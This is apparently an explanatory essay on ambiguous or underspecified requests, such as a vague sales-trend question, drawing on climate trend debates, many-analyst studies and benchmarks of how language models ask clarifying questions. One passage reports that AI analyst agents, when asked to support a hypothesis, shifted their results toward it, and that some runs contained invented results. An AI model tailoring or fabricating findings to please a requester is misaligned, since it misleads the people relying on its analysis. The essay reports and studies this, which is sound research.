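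Zhu excluded August after seeing the result for that month. This would normally be suspicious, but the August prices came from a different source, which probably explains the apparent drop, since the 203 models with prices in both July and August had a median change of zero. Zhu also discloses the decision and reports the result with August included, so a reader who disagrees can use that instead.

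### Warming from 1951 and from 1998

The best-known dispute about a start date is probably the one over global warming. In 2013, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, reported that the earth's surface had warmed by 0.12°C per decade from 1951 to 2012, but by only 0.05°C per decade from 1998 to 2012 (uncertainty range −0.05 to 0.15). Many people took the lower rate as evidence that warming had paused.

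The year 1998 was exceptionally hot because of a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, so a trend that starts that year has a high first point. The IPCC noted this in the same report. It also gave the trend for the fifteen years starting in 1996, which was 0.14°C per decade, above the long-term rate and nearly three times the estimate starting in 1998.

Short trends are sensitive in this way for a mathematical reason. If yearly values scatter around a straight line with standard deviation σ, independently of each other, the standard error of a slope fitted to n years is

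SE = σ √(12 / (n³ − n))

By this formula, the slope over 15 years is about eight times as uncertain as the slope over 62 years. Temperatures in neighbouring years aren't independent, and the IPCC's ranges differ by a factor of about three, which is still a large difference.

In 2015, Thomas Karl and colleagues at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration also revised the data, correcting for differences between the sea temperatures that ships and buoys measure. Their estimate for 1998 to 2012 rose from 0.039 to 0.086°C per decade. The IPCC concluded in its 2021 report that the slowdown had been temporary. The figure of 0.05 was an accurate summary of the data available in 2013 but a poor guide to later temperatures.

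### Twenty-nine teams and one question

Analysts can also reach different answers when they are given the same data and the same question. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams of researchers the same records of 2,053 soccer players and 3,147 referees, and asked whether referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones.

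The teams reported their results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means the odds of a red card are twice as high for players with the darkest skin as for those with the lightest. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in the expected direction and nine found no significant effect. No team found a significant effect in the opposite direction. Much of the disagreement was therefore about the size of the effect and whether the evidence for it was strong enough.

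The teams used 21 different combinations of covariates, the other factors that an analysis holds constant. A team that includes a player's position compares dark-skinned defenders with light-skinned defenders, while a team that leaves it out also compares defenders with strikers. Choosing covariates therefore partly means choosing a baseline. Some choices are easier to defend than others, but Silberzahn and colleagues found that neither the analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs nor peer ratings of the analyses readily explained the differences in results.

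The sales request leaves much more open than this question did, because the organisers had already chosen red cards as the outcome and decided which records to use. A summary by the Association for Psychological Science, *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*, suggests that future projects give teams more open-ended questions and more choice of what to measure. Those teams' answers would presumably differ more than these did.

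### Repeating the experiment with AI analysts

Studies like this take a lot of coordination, but language models have made them much easier to repeat. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave AI agents the soccer data and two other datasets, one from a trial of AI assistance in programming and one from surveys of American voters. Each agent received a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, then independently cleaned the data, chose a statistical model and wrote a report. A separate AI auditor rejected analyses with serious flaws, such as invented results, and 3,303 of 4,946 runs passed.

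Even the runs that passed often reached opposite conclusions. One hypothesis was that ideology and policy positions are more closely linked in people who watch more television news. The estimated effects ranged from negative to positive, depending on choices such as how many covariates to include and how to combine surveys from different years, which is again a choice about the period.

Bertran and colleagues also varied the prompt. They told some agents that the hypothesis was probably false, others that it was probably true, and others to search for the analysis that best supported it. The share of approved runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, with the strongest request for support than with the most sceptical instructions. Most of this difference came from asking for support. Describing the hypothesis as plausible instead of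 implausible had only a modest effect.

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports stronger effects of belief. Agents given opposing prior beliefs in four fields, from political science to biology, often reported opposing conclusions from the same data and question. The two studies used different questions, so it is hard to say why their results differ. But in both, the wording of the prompt affected the analysis even when the question stayed the same. A manager who writes "Show me that the new product line is working" may well get an analysis of a more favourable period than one who asks how the line is doing.

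*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that results differed even between runs with identical prompts and settings. The study used only one task and one dataset, and the models had a single attempt to write their code, so the variation may be different for agents that check their work. Still, a manager who gets two different answers about sales can't assume that the sales changed in between.

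More detailed instructions can reduce the spread. Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the written method of one of the human teams that analyzed the soccer data and let them depart from it for a good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around that team's result. The experiment covered only one team's method, but it suggests that a reader can get fairly consistent answers once someone has written down the main choices. This agreement doesn't show that the written method was the best one, since agents can agree closely while answering the wrong question.

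It is also hard to list every choice in advance. *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a paper on mapping AI analysts' choices, describes a study in which about a third of the 1,120 choices recovered from the analyses were not on the researchers' prepared list. In one case, an unlisted choice changed the conclusion. In the invented sales table, if D tripled its revenue because the company bought a competitor, whether to count that as growth could matter more than whether to use dollars or percentages.

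### When a start date misleads

An analyst can have good reasons for starting a trend at a particular date. The purpose may require it, as when a manager reviews a three-year contract. A change in the business, such as closing half its shops, may have made older figures irrelevant. Comparable data may not exist for earlier years. In each case, the analyst could have chosen the date before seeing the trend.

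The trouble starts when someone tries several dates and keeps the one with the most convenient result. Suppose monthly sales only fluctuate at random, with no trend at all, and an analyst compares the latest month with any one of the previous k months. The latest month is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all k + 1 months. The probability that at least one earlier month was lower and at least one was higher is therefore

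1 − 2 / (k + 1)

An analyst who can choose any of twelve earlier months as the baseline can truthfully report either growth or decline in 85% of cases, even though the months differ only by chance.

Using different periods for different lines can be just as misleading. From the invented table, someone could write that A is up 40% since 2021, E is up 8% since 2021 and B is down only 6% since 2025. All three figures are correct, but E lost more than a quarter of its revenue in the past year and B has lost 40% since 2021, so the summary makes the company look healthier than it is. Even with the dates included, few readers would notice that the last one is different, and the mismatch is even harder to catch if an assistant picks the periods without mentioning them.

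An answer can also mislead when its conclusion doesn't fit the period, even if nobody chose the dates to get a particular result. "E fell by 28% in 2026" is a fair answer for a manager who has to order stock, but calling E a declining business requires more than one year of evidence, particularly since 2025 may have been an unusually good year. The table has no figures for 2022 to 2024, so it can't show whether 2025 was unusual.

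One remedy is a multiverse analysis, in which the analyst runs every defensible version of an analysis and reports all the results. The Association for Psychological Science's summary attributes this remedy to Silberzahn and colleagues. The table of four lists is a very small multiverse analysis of the sales request. The method depends on what counts as defensible, because including readings that nobody would want makes the answer look more uncertain than it is. For example, a manager deciding what to stock next month has little use for five-year percentages.

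A quicker check is to move the start date a little and see whether the conclusion changes. Moving it from 1998 to 1996 removed the apparent slowdown in warming. Zhu's estimate of how fast the price per token fell changes from 40% to 35% a year when the series starts a month later, so prices still fell, but the exact rate depends on the start date. If the result changes direction, as it does for E between 2021 and 2025, the answer should give both figures with their dates.

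## Tests of models on questions with several readings

In most tests of how language models handle underspecified questions, people first list the readings of each question. Researchers then give the question to a model and score whether it detects several readings, gives answers that match the listed readings, or asks which reading the user wants. The papers usually call a question "ambiguous" if it has several readings, even if no word in it has two meanings.

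### Listing the readings

*AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) is a test built from questions that people had typed into Google. One was "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" The film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and opened in cinemas on 16 November, so both dates are correct. Annotators searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer and, if they found more than one, wrote a slightly reworded version of the question for each. The dataset covers 14,042 questions, and more than half of those in its development and test sets had at least two answers, though many of these questions look clear to someone who hasn't read up on the subject.

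Even careful annotators miss readings. Min and colleagues measured agreement with F1, a score that combines precision P (the share of the given answers that are on a reference list) and recall R (the share of the reference list that the given answers include):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Annotators who worked separately agreed with each other at an F1 of only 0.61. After other annotators checked and merged the lists, a sample of the results agreed with the judgment of the paper's authors at 0.89.

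If a model answers one reading of a question correctly and doesn't mention the others, its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/n, where n is the number of readings, so its F1 is 2/(n + 1). That is 0.67 for two readings and 0.06 for 32, which is how many the sales request has if each of its five open points has two options.

Questions in AmbigQA rarely have nearly that many readings. They average 2.1 answers each, partly because Min and colleagues told annotators to cover at most the three most recent events before 2018 for questions like when the new season of *Family Guy* comes out. Without this limit, the lists could have become too long to manage.

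Later tests also scored clarifying questions. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) provides a clarifying question for each of 5,653 ambiguous questions. It splits the model's work into detecting the ambiguity, asking about it, and answering once the user has replied. *CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) contains about 12,000 items in eight categories, one of which covers questions that omit the time, such as "How many goals did Argentina score in the World Cup?"

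Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, Vicuna and three versions of Llama 2, all of which are now long out of date. GPT-3.5 did best, but all of the models had trouble identifying ambiguous questions and asking useful questions about them. Telling the models to reason step by step or showing them examples helped only a little, and may have made the smaller models overconfident.

### The richest club in the championship

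Underspecified questions can also distort tests that aren't about ambiguity. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, suspected that models score badly on question-answering benchmarks partly because the questions are underspecified. Their title is a question from Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches that AmbigQA also uses. The question doesn't specify the championship, the year or what "richest" means. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered Leicester City, which the benchmark counts as wrong.

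That answer makes some sense, because English football has a second division called the Championship and Leicester City has played in it. The paper rewords the question to ask which club in the English Premier League had the highest revenue according to the most recent financial reports. This specifies the league, the criterion and the period, and the answer becomes Manchester City. Someone who wanted to know about the second division would get the wrong club.

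Huang and colleagues tested how well ten language models could identify underspecified questions, using 855 questions that other researchers had labelled. They chose Qwen3-4B, which matched 71% of the labels, and 77% on a smaller set that a linguist had checked, and used it to classify 3,824 questions from four benchmarks. It classified 15.9% of the questions from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, as underspecified. The share was highest, at 53.4%, for FRAMES, which tests whether models can combine facts from several documents.

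These shares are rough, because the classifier makes mistakes and Huang and colleagues didn't measure how those mistakes are distributed in each benchmark. If it mislabelled 23% of clear questions and 23% of underspecified ones, it would flag at least 23% of any benchmark, even one with only clear questions. It flagged less than 23% of TriviaQA, so its error rate can't be 23% for both kinds of question.

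GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored significantly lower on the flagged questions than on the others. That alone doesn't prove that the missing details caused the lower scores, since the flagged questions may also be harder in other ways. Huang and colleagues therefore had the two models rewrite the flagged questions to be fully specified, and gave each model the other's rewrites to answer. The table shows F1 as a percentage, calculated here from the words that an answer shares with the reference answer:

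| Benchmark | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, rewritten | Gemini, original | Gemini, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0 | 57.3 | 38.8 | 50.0 |
| HotpotQA | 34.6 | 51.8 | 41.2 | 50.6 |
| TriviaQA | 75.8 | 83.6 | 76.0 | 74.4 |
| FRAMES | 24.4 | 41.6 | 37.1 | 46.5 |

Scores rose in seven of the eight cases. But the rewriting model was given the correct answers, so the gains are an upper bound, as Huang and colleagues point out. An assistant that has only the user's words can't infer that "championship" is supposed to mean the Premier League. With the answers available, the rewriting model can also add clues that make a question easier as well as clearer. Nobody reviewed the rewrites by hand, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some may have become too easy.

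The paper's text and tables differ on two results. In the text, GPT-4o rises to 56.7 on HotpotQA and Gemini rises to 57.5 on FRAMES, while the tables consistently give 51.8 and 46.5. Both scores rise either way, but the gains are considerably larger in the text.

Huang and colleagues conclude that unclear wording, not the models' limitations, is the main source of errors on these questions, but their figures suggest it plays a smaller role. They also had a language model compare each answer with the reference. By this measure, rewriting the questions closed 21% to 54% of the gap to a perfect score, and more than half of the gap remained in seven of the eight cases. The classifier still labeled 14% to 28% of the rewrites underspecified, depending on the benchmark and the model, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

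### Recognising ambiguity without asking

Once a model has recognised that a question is ambiguous, it can still answer without mentioning it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested how often this happens with 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, of which 575 were ambiguous and 425 clear. Ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Qwen family first simply answered the questions. In a separate task, the same models judged whether each question was ambiguous. Another model, GPT-5 nano, checked the answers for clarifying questions and refusals. Here are the results for six of the ten models:

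| Model | Called ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Called ambiguous: clear questions | Asked for clarification: ambiguous questions | Asked for clarification: clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
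| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

Nine of the ten models classified more than half of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous when asked to judge them, but at most 4.9% of any model's responses to those questions included a request for clarification.

The models recognised ambiguity less well than the first column suggests, because they also called many clear questions ambiguous. The difference between the first two columns is a better measure, since a model that labelled questions at random would score about zero. It ranges from 1.5 percentage points for Qwen2.5-14B to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If GPT-4o had asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would have asked about well over half of the clear questions. Some of those questions may in fact be ambiguous, though, since AmbigQA's annotators easily missed readings.

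Claude 3.5 Haiku asked the most clarifying questions, but it asked them about as often when the original question was clear as when it was ambiguous. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked fewer, almost all in response to ambiguous questions.

A model can indicate how it read a question without asking a clarifying question. It can cover two readings by giving both Harry Potter dates, or at least hint at its reading by writing "in cinemas, on 16 November 2001". Su and Cardie didn't count such responses separately. They also told the models to answer directly, which probably discouraged clarifying questions.

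The labels also contain some noise. When GPT-5 nano labelled GPT-4.1's responses to ambiguous questions, it recorded an answer in 99.5% of them, a clarifying question in 0.3% and no refusals. By the labelling definitions, at least 99.2% of the responses should count as plain answers, but GPT-5 nano labelled only 91.7% that way. Even if all the remaining responses contained a clarifying question that it missed, GPT-4.1 would have asked one in only about 8% of cases.

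Each model also answered the questions with retrieved Wikipedia passages about the subject. This raised average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55%, but made clarifying questions even rarer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 2.3% to 0.3%.

Su and Cardie's explanation is that the passages act as a cue that the question has an answer. The models' separate judgments of ambiguity offer some support for this. With passages, GPT-4o labeled 62% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, down from 80% without them, and 36% of the clear ones, down from 62%. If it had searched the passages for other readings, it should have got better at spotting ambiguous questions, as AmbigQA's annotators did when they read Wikipedia. But four of the ten models labeled more of the ambiguous questions ambiguous with passages. A test with irrelevant passages could show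 whether any text at all makes models less likely to ask for clarification.

An attached sales file might work the same way, since it lets an assistant calculate an answer immediately. This is a guess, because Su and Cardie tested only Wikipedia passages.

The ten models are also old for a paper from May 2026. The newest, GPT-4.1, came out in April 2025. (One appendix table lists Claude 4.5 models where the others list Claude 3.5, but it reports only accuracy.) Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards direct answers. Developers may have changed their training since, so assistants in late 2026 could ask much more often, or even less often.

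### Missing periods

A question that doesn't specify a time period can have different correct answers for different years. In *Detecting Temporal Ambiguity in Questions*, Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues (2024) collected 8,162 questions and labelled 3,879 of them ambiguous for this reason, including "Who was the president of NBC Universal?"

Their detection method compares a model's answers to the same question for different years, so the model doesn't have to judge ambiguity itself. A program adds a year to the question, such as "as of 2001?", has the model answer it, and repeats this for other years. If any later answer differs from the first, the program classifies the question as ambiguous. For most questions, it searched the years from 2000 to 2024. Checking every second year worked about as well as checking every year and required fewer comparisons.

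The method was only moderately successful. The best version, which used a large Qwen model, reached an F1 of 0.70. A program that called every question ambiguous would have an F1 of 0.64, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.475, the share of ambiguous questions in the dataset. The best accuracy was 65%, compared with 52% for calling every question clear.

The method can fail when the model lacks the relevant facts. If it gives a wrong answer for one year, a question whose answer never changes will look ambiguous. This may be why the smallest Llama model tested flagged nearly all the ambiguous questions but also most of the clear ones. An assistant with a sales file is less likely to have this problem, because it can calculate the three trends over one year and over five years and check whether the lists differ.

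When Piryani and colleagues instead asked GPT-4 directly whether questions were ambiguous, without giving it examples, it labelled almost all of them ambiguous. It found 99.8% of the ambiguous questions, but its precision was 0.477, barely better than labelling every question ambiguous. In Su and Cardie's test, a model also called GPT-4 found only 15% of the ambiguous questions. The two studies used different questions and prompts, and possibly different versions of GPT-4. Still, the difference is so large that it is risky to treat the result from one prompt as a measure of a model's ability to recognise ambiguity.

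### Questions about data

Questions about data analysis can also leave out thresholds and methods. In *Interactive Evaluation of Language Models for Data Analysis*, Dutta, Gupta and colleagues (2025) present ConDABench, a test with 1,420 problems. They extracted questions and answers from 338 published analyses of public data and had language models write code that reproduces each answer.

One question is about the link between the budgets and ratings of low-budget horror films. The source article gives a correlation of −0.1259 but doesn't say what counts as low-budget, so the code generator had to try different cutoffs until its result matched, and it settled on $1 million. Any other cutoff would probably have produced a different correlation. A model taking the test can ask for the cutoff, and a simulated user with access to the code will provide it but is supposed not to volunteer such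 details.

OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the systems tested, with relatively short conversations. GPT-4.1 came close but needed many more exchanges. Dutta and colleagues found that newer models tended to solve more problems with less interaction. They take this as a sign that developers are improving models' ability to work alone more than their ability to collaborate.

Other explanations are possible. Many of the problems may not depend much on an unstated choice, or newer models may be better at guessing the choice a typical analyst would make. The articles are also public, so some models may have seen them in training. The test treats the original article's answer as correct. A model that clearly states that it counted films under $5 million as low-budget can fail if the article used a different cutoff, even though the model's answer might satisfy a real user.

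Other tests of data analysis have the same problem more often. Gomm and colleagues sampled up to 500 questions from each of 15 datasets and used GPT-5 to label whether each question specified the subject, the period, the place or other scope, the goal and the method. They counted a question as unambiguous only if it specified all five, which helps explain why so few qualified. The share of unambiguous questions was especially low in two sets of more complex analysis tasks. Many questions specified the method but not exactly which data to use, yet most of the datasets accept only one answer.

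Gomm and colleagues passed a question with no time period if it was reasonable to assume that the user wanted recent data, so the sales request might pass on that point. An expert reviewed and corrected GPT-5's labels for 148 of the questions, and agreed with the labels for 95% of them. Agreement might have been lower if the expert had judged the questions without seeing GPT-5's labels first.

### When the model or the prompt changes

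A model that correctly guesses an unstated preference may stop doing so after an update. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured this in *What Prompts Don't Say* for prompts that developers write when they build a model into a product. For example, the developer of a travel assistant may want it to mention visa requirements but forget to put this in the prompt.

Yang and colleagues drew up 20 requirements each for explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt stated ten of the 20, in different combinations, so the researchers could compare how often models met the same requirement when it was stated and when it wasn't. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. They were much better at guessing requirements about format (70.7%) than requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as warning about the weather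 (22.9%).

These guesses were less stable than the models' responses to explicit instructions. Across prompts for the same task, the rate at which models met a requirement varied more than twice as much when the requirement was missing. Over updates to GPT-4o and Llama 3, that rate fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to make its answers easy to skim.

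If the travel assistant's developer wrote down every requirement, the assistant might follow them less accurately. In the same study, models' accuracy on stated requirements fell by as much as 19% as prompts included more of them. The study tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may handle long lists of instructions better.

Yang and colleagues didn't test whether a model's choice of criterion or baseline is equally unstable. If it is, a manager who sends the same sales request every month could start getting trends ranked by percentage instead of euros after a model update.

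### Why "key trends" falls outside these tests

Nearly all of the tests so far depend on a short list of correct answers, which annotators can compile for a film's release date but not easily for a question that uses a word like "key". Huang and colleagues checked labels with a taxonomy that has a category for questions with an unspecified standard or preference, such as a request for the best smartwatches of 2023. They write that such a question can have many readings, or even infinitely many, but the benchmarks they ran their models on score each question against its reference answer.

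*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026), a paper on detecting ambiguous questions, doesn't score responses to questions with an open-ended range of answers, because no finite list could contain all the good ones. It also doesn't score responses to obviously ambiguous questions, because the reference reply would only be a general request for more detail. Likewise, Dutta and colleagues write that ConDABench doesn't cover exploratory requests like "Give me some insights about this data", a request very close to asking for key trends.

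The results may therefore be a poor guide to how assistants handle the sales request. A model that almost never asks about release dates might ask about "key" more often, because the gap is easier to see, or even less often, because almost any list of three trends looks reasonable. Wen and colleagues' tests of deep research agents are closer to this kind of request, and the agents most often showed no sign of having detected the gap.

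The tests also don't show which reading the person wanted. Min and colleagues worked from the text of Google searches and couldn't ask the people who typed them. Most people who want to know when a Harry Potter film came out probably mean in cinemas, and giving them that date is better than asking a clarifying question. A test that treats both dates as equally plausible can't credit a model for choosing the more likely one.

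Researchers could build a similar test for the sales request by running a multiverse analysis of a company's data. They would then check whether an assistant's list matches one of the results and whether the assistant states which reading it used. They would still have to agree on which readings to include, and AmbigQA's annotators found that hard even for factual questions with two or three answers.

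## Asking, stating an assumption or covering several readings: decision analysis, simulated dialogues and human judgments

Whether an assistant should ask about an underspecified request depends on how likely its best guess is to be right, how bad a wrong guess would be, and how much trouble a question causes. Decision theory combines these factors in an expected value, found by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding the products.

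### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the sales request has only three readings. The manager wants trends ranked by revenue gained since last year (probability 0.6), by the gap between revenue and plan (0.3) or by percentage growth (0.1). An answer based on the right reading is worth 1 to her, and one based on a wrong reading is worth 0.2 because she still learns something about sales.

If the assistant silently assumes the most likely reading, the expected value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. If it first asks which reading she wants and she tells it, the value is 1 − c, where c is the value lost because she has to read the question, reply and wait. Asking is better than silently assuming a reading if c is below 0.32.

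A stated assumption gives the manager a chance to correct the assistant. If a correction costs her 0.3, a corrected answer is worth 0.7. The expected value then depends on how often she notices that the assistant chose the wrong reading:

| Alternative to asking | Expected value | Asking is better if c is below |
|---|---|---|
| Silent answer | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Stated assumption, she notices half the time | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.78 | 0.22 |
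| Stated assumption, she always notices | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88 | 0.12 |

The 0.45 in the second row is the average of 0.7 and 0.2. In general, asking is better than stating an assumption if

c < (1 − p) [qk + (1 − q)(1 − w)]

where p is the probability of the likeliest reading, q is the chance that the user notices a mismatch, k is the cost of correcting it, and w is the value of a wrong answer that she doesn't correct. A silent answer is the case where q is 0.

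The value of a wrong answer, w, can vary a lot. If the wrong reading gives two of the same three trends, w might be 0.7, and asking is then better than answering silently only if it reduces the value of the exchange by less than 0.12. If the wrong answer would lead the manager to order the wrong stock, w could be −1, and asking would be worthwhile even if it reduced that value by 0.7. An assistant with the sales file can roughly estimate w by comparing the lists under each reading before it decides whether to ask.

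Longer tasks raise both c and k. A question that comes up an hour into an analysis may wait until the manager is back from lunch, and a wrong assumption may mean redoing the hour's work. This favours asking before the work begins.

### When the user doesn't know either

The weak premise in this calculation is that the user knows which reading she wants. A manager who has never thought about the baseline may pick one at random when the assistant asks, and an employee may have to guess what the manager wants. If r is the probability that the reply names the right reading, asking is worth

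r + 0.2(1 − r) − c

At r = 0.6, the value of asking is 0.68 − c, which is worse than a silent answer however small c is. If c is 0.1, asking beats the silent answer only when r is above 0.725.

The same problem affects stated assumptions, because a user who doesn't know which baseline she needs can't notice that the assistant used the wrong one. Some people may need to see a few results before they know what they want. For others, asking about the purpose could work better than asking about the baseline. An employee who doesn't know whether to compare with last year or the plan may well know that the slide is for a board meeting. The calculation also ignores the possibility that asking will prompt the employee to go back to the manager and find out which baseline to use.

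### Choosing which question to ask

An assistant that decides to ask still has to choose a question. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation*, propose a method for systems that turn everyday questions into database queries. One of their examples is "Show me the top performers from last year", where "last year" could mean the calendar or fiscal year, and "top performers" could mean the people with the highest sales, the best performance ratings or the most satisfied customers.

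The system first has a language model write several possible queries and give each a probability. It then measures how uncertain it is by calculating the entropy of these probabilities, in bits:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is zero if one query has all the probability, and highest if all the queries are equally likely. The expected information gain of a question is the current entropy minus the average entropy that will remain after the reply. The system asks the question with the highest gain, drops the queries that don't fit the reply, and repeats this until one query is probable enough.

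Qiu and colleagues use the example "List employees who joined after 2020 in sales" and assume that the request could mean any of four queries, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The entropy, which measures uncertainty about the intended query, is 1.922 bits. One clarifying question would separate a query with probability 0.2 from the other three. There is a 0.8 chance that the reply leaves three queries, with 1.5 bits of entropy, and a 0.2 chance that it leaves only one, with none. The average remaining entropy is therefore 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 bits, a gain of 0.722 bits. A question that divides the queries into groups with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would be better because it would gain 0.971 bits.

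Suppose a user asks for the top performers, and the system assigns a probability of 0.9 to the calendar year and 0.1 to the fiscal year. For the criterion, it assigns 0.5 to sales, 0.3 to ratings and 0.2 to customer satisfaction. Asking about the year would gain 0.47 bits of information and asking about the criterion would gain 1.49, so the system should ask about the criterion first.

Information gain doesn't measure how much a difference matters to the user. In the employee example, asking whether the list should show every column or only names and ID numbers would gain 0.971 bits, and so would asking whether "after 2020" includes people who joined during 2020. Extra columns are a minor nuisance, but misreading the date could add a year of new staff to the list. A better rule would be to ask the question that most increases the expected value of the answer, which requires estimating how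 much each mistake would matter to the user.

Qiu and colleagues tested their rule on 290 database questions for which the model gave no query a probability of 0.7 or more. The final query returned the right result in 76.6% of cases, compared with 73.4% for the next best rule, which treats all possible replies as equally likely. This is a modest improvement of about nine questions. The system can only ask about readings that the language model included among its candidates.

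### Ambiguity that depends on the model

Two models given the same question can face different choices. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, use the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one, but a model that knows only the 2016 film has just one answer to give. The paper uses "world ambiguity" for the full set of valid answers to a question and "model ambiguity" for the part of that set that a particular model knows.

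They conclude from this that a model should decline to answer if it can produce no valid answer, answer if it can produce one, and ask for clarification if it can produce several. To estimate how many it can produce, their method has the model list possible answers, write a more specific question for each, and answer those questions. It keeps only the answers that the model reliably gives again. In most of their tests, this was better at choosing between the three actions than asking the model directly what to do.

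The idea may help explain why models so rarely ask for clarification unprompted, since some may be able to give only one of the answers. But a model that can answer only for the 2016 film may still recognise that there are others. It should then at least say which film its answer is about, which the rule doesn't require. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out readings that a model can recognise but not answer.

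Business requests often have readings like this. By this rule, a comparison with the market doesn't count as an option for an assistant that has only the sales file. But the manager may have a market report she could attach if the assistant asked. A clarifying question can bring in new data as well as settle which reading she wants.

### Putting a price on questions

Researchers have started to include the cost of asking in their tests. RegretBench, which Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, built from three existing datasets, gives a model a question with several readings. The benchmark picks one of the readings at random, and a simulated user, played by GPT-5 Nano, answers the model's questions accordingly. The model can ask up to five times. Its reward for the conversation is

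R = U − C − P

U is 1 if the model reaches the right reading and 0 otherwise. C is a penalty that grows with the number of tokens the model writes. P is a further penalty for behaviour such as asking questions that don't help tell the readings apart, or continuing to ask once the reading is clear.

Regret is the difference between this reward and that of a reference planner, a program that works directly with the list of readings and the useful questions about them. Ta and colleagues scale it so that 0 means the model did as well as the planner and 1 means it did no better than answering immediately. These are the results for five of the models on factual questions:

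| Model | Right reading | Questions per conversation | Reward | Scaled regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.4 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, without reasoning | 75.4% | 1.2 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.1 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.1 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

Llama 4 Scout found the right reading about as often as GPT-4.1 but asked nearly twice as many questions, which offset almost all of its gain from asking. K2Think V2 would have done far better if it had answered immediately.

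The ranking depends on the penalty per token. Halving it would give Gemini 3.1 Pro a reward of 0.73 and GPT-4.1 a reward of 0.72, turning their virtual tie into a small lead for Gemini. The penalty covers what the model writes but not the user's time, which probably matters more to most people.

GPT-4.1 almost never asked for clarification in Su and Cardie's test, where they prompted it to answer directly, but it asked more than one question per conversation in RegretBench. One likely reason is that RegretBench presents asking and answering as two possible actions. Another is that Ta and colleagues removed questions whose ambiguity isn't visible from the wording and questions with one dominant reading. The remaining readings are equally likely in the benchmark, so a guess is also less likely to be right than in the sales example, where one reading has a probability of 0.6.

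Less helpful simulated users made conversations longer. When the user gave vague replies, Qwen 3.5 Flash asked 2.0 questions instead of 1.1, and when the replies were sometimes contradictory, it asked 2.3. Its success rate fell from 71% to 67% in both cases. Llama 4 Maverick also asked more questions, but its success rate stayed at about 77%.

A separate test used requests for product recommendations, in which the model had to find out what the user wanted. These are closer to the sales request than factual questions are. The best of the three models tested, Llama 4 Maverick, had a scaled regret of 0.99, so with the penalty for asking questions included, it did about as well as if it had answered immediately. The other two did worse.

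### Searching, guessing or asking

An assistant with web search can also look for more information before deciding whether to ask. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests this with DiscoBench, a set of 211 questions, mostly in Chinese. Each question requires several steps, and one to three of those steps contain an ambiguity or a factual error that only the user can clear up. If the agent asks about the right thing, a simulated user gives it a clue.

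One question depends on identifying a city in the "top three" for beer festivals, without specifying whether that means in the world or in China. Munich is on a list of the world's top three, Harbin is on a list of China's, and both fit the other details. The agents had more trouble detecting missing criteria like this than factual errors, probably because search results contradict an error but are consistent with either city.

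The best of the eleven models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43.1% of the questions correctly, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 40.8%. On versions without the ambiguities, these two models scored 71.4% and 81.0%. Reminding the models that questions might be ambiguous raised average accuracy from 28.6% to 33.7% across the ten models with usable results. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved to 53.1%, but Claude Opus 4.7 got slightly worse.

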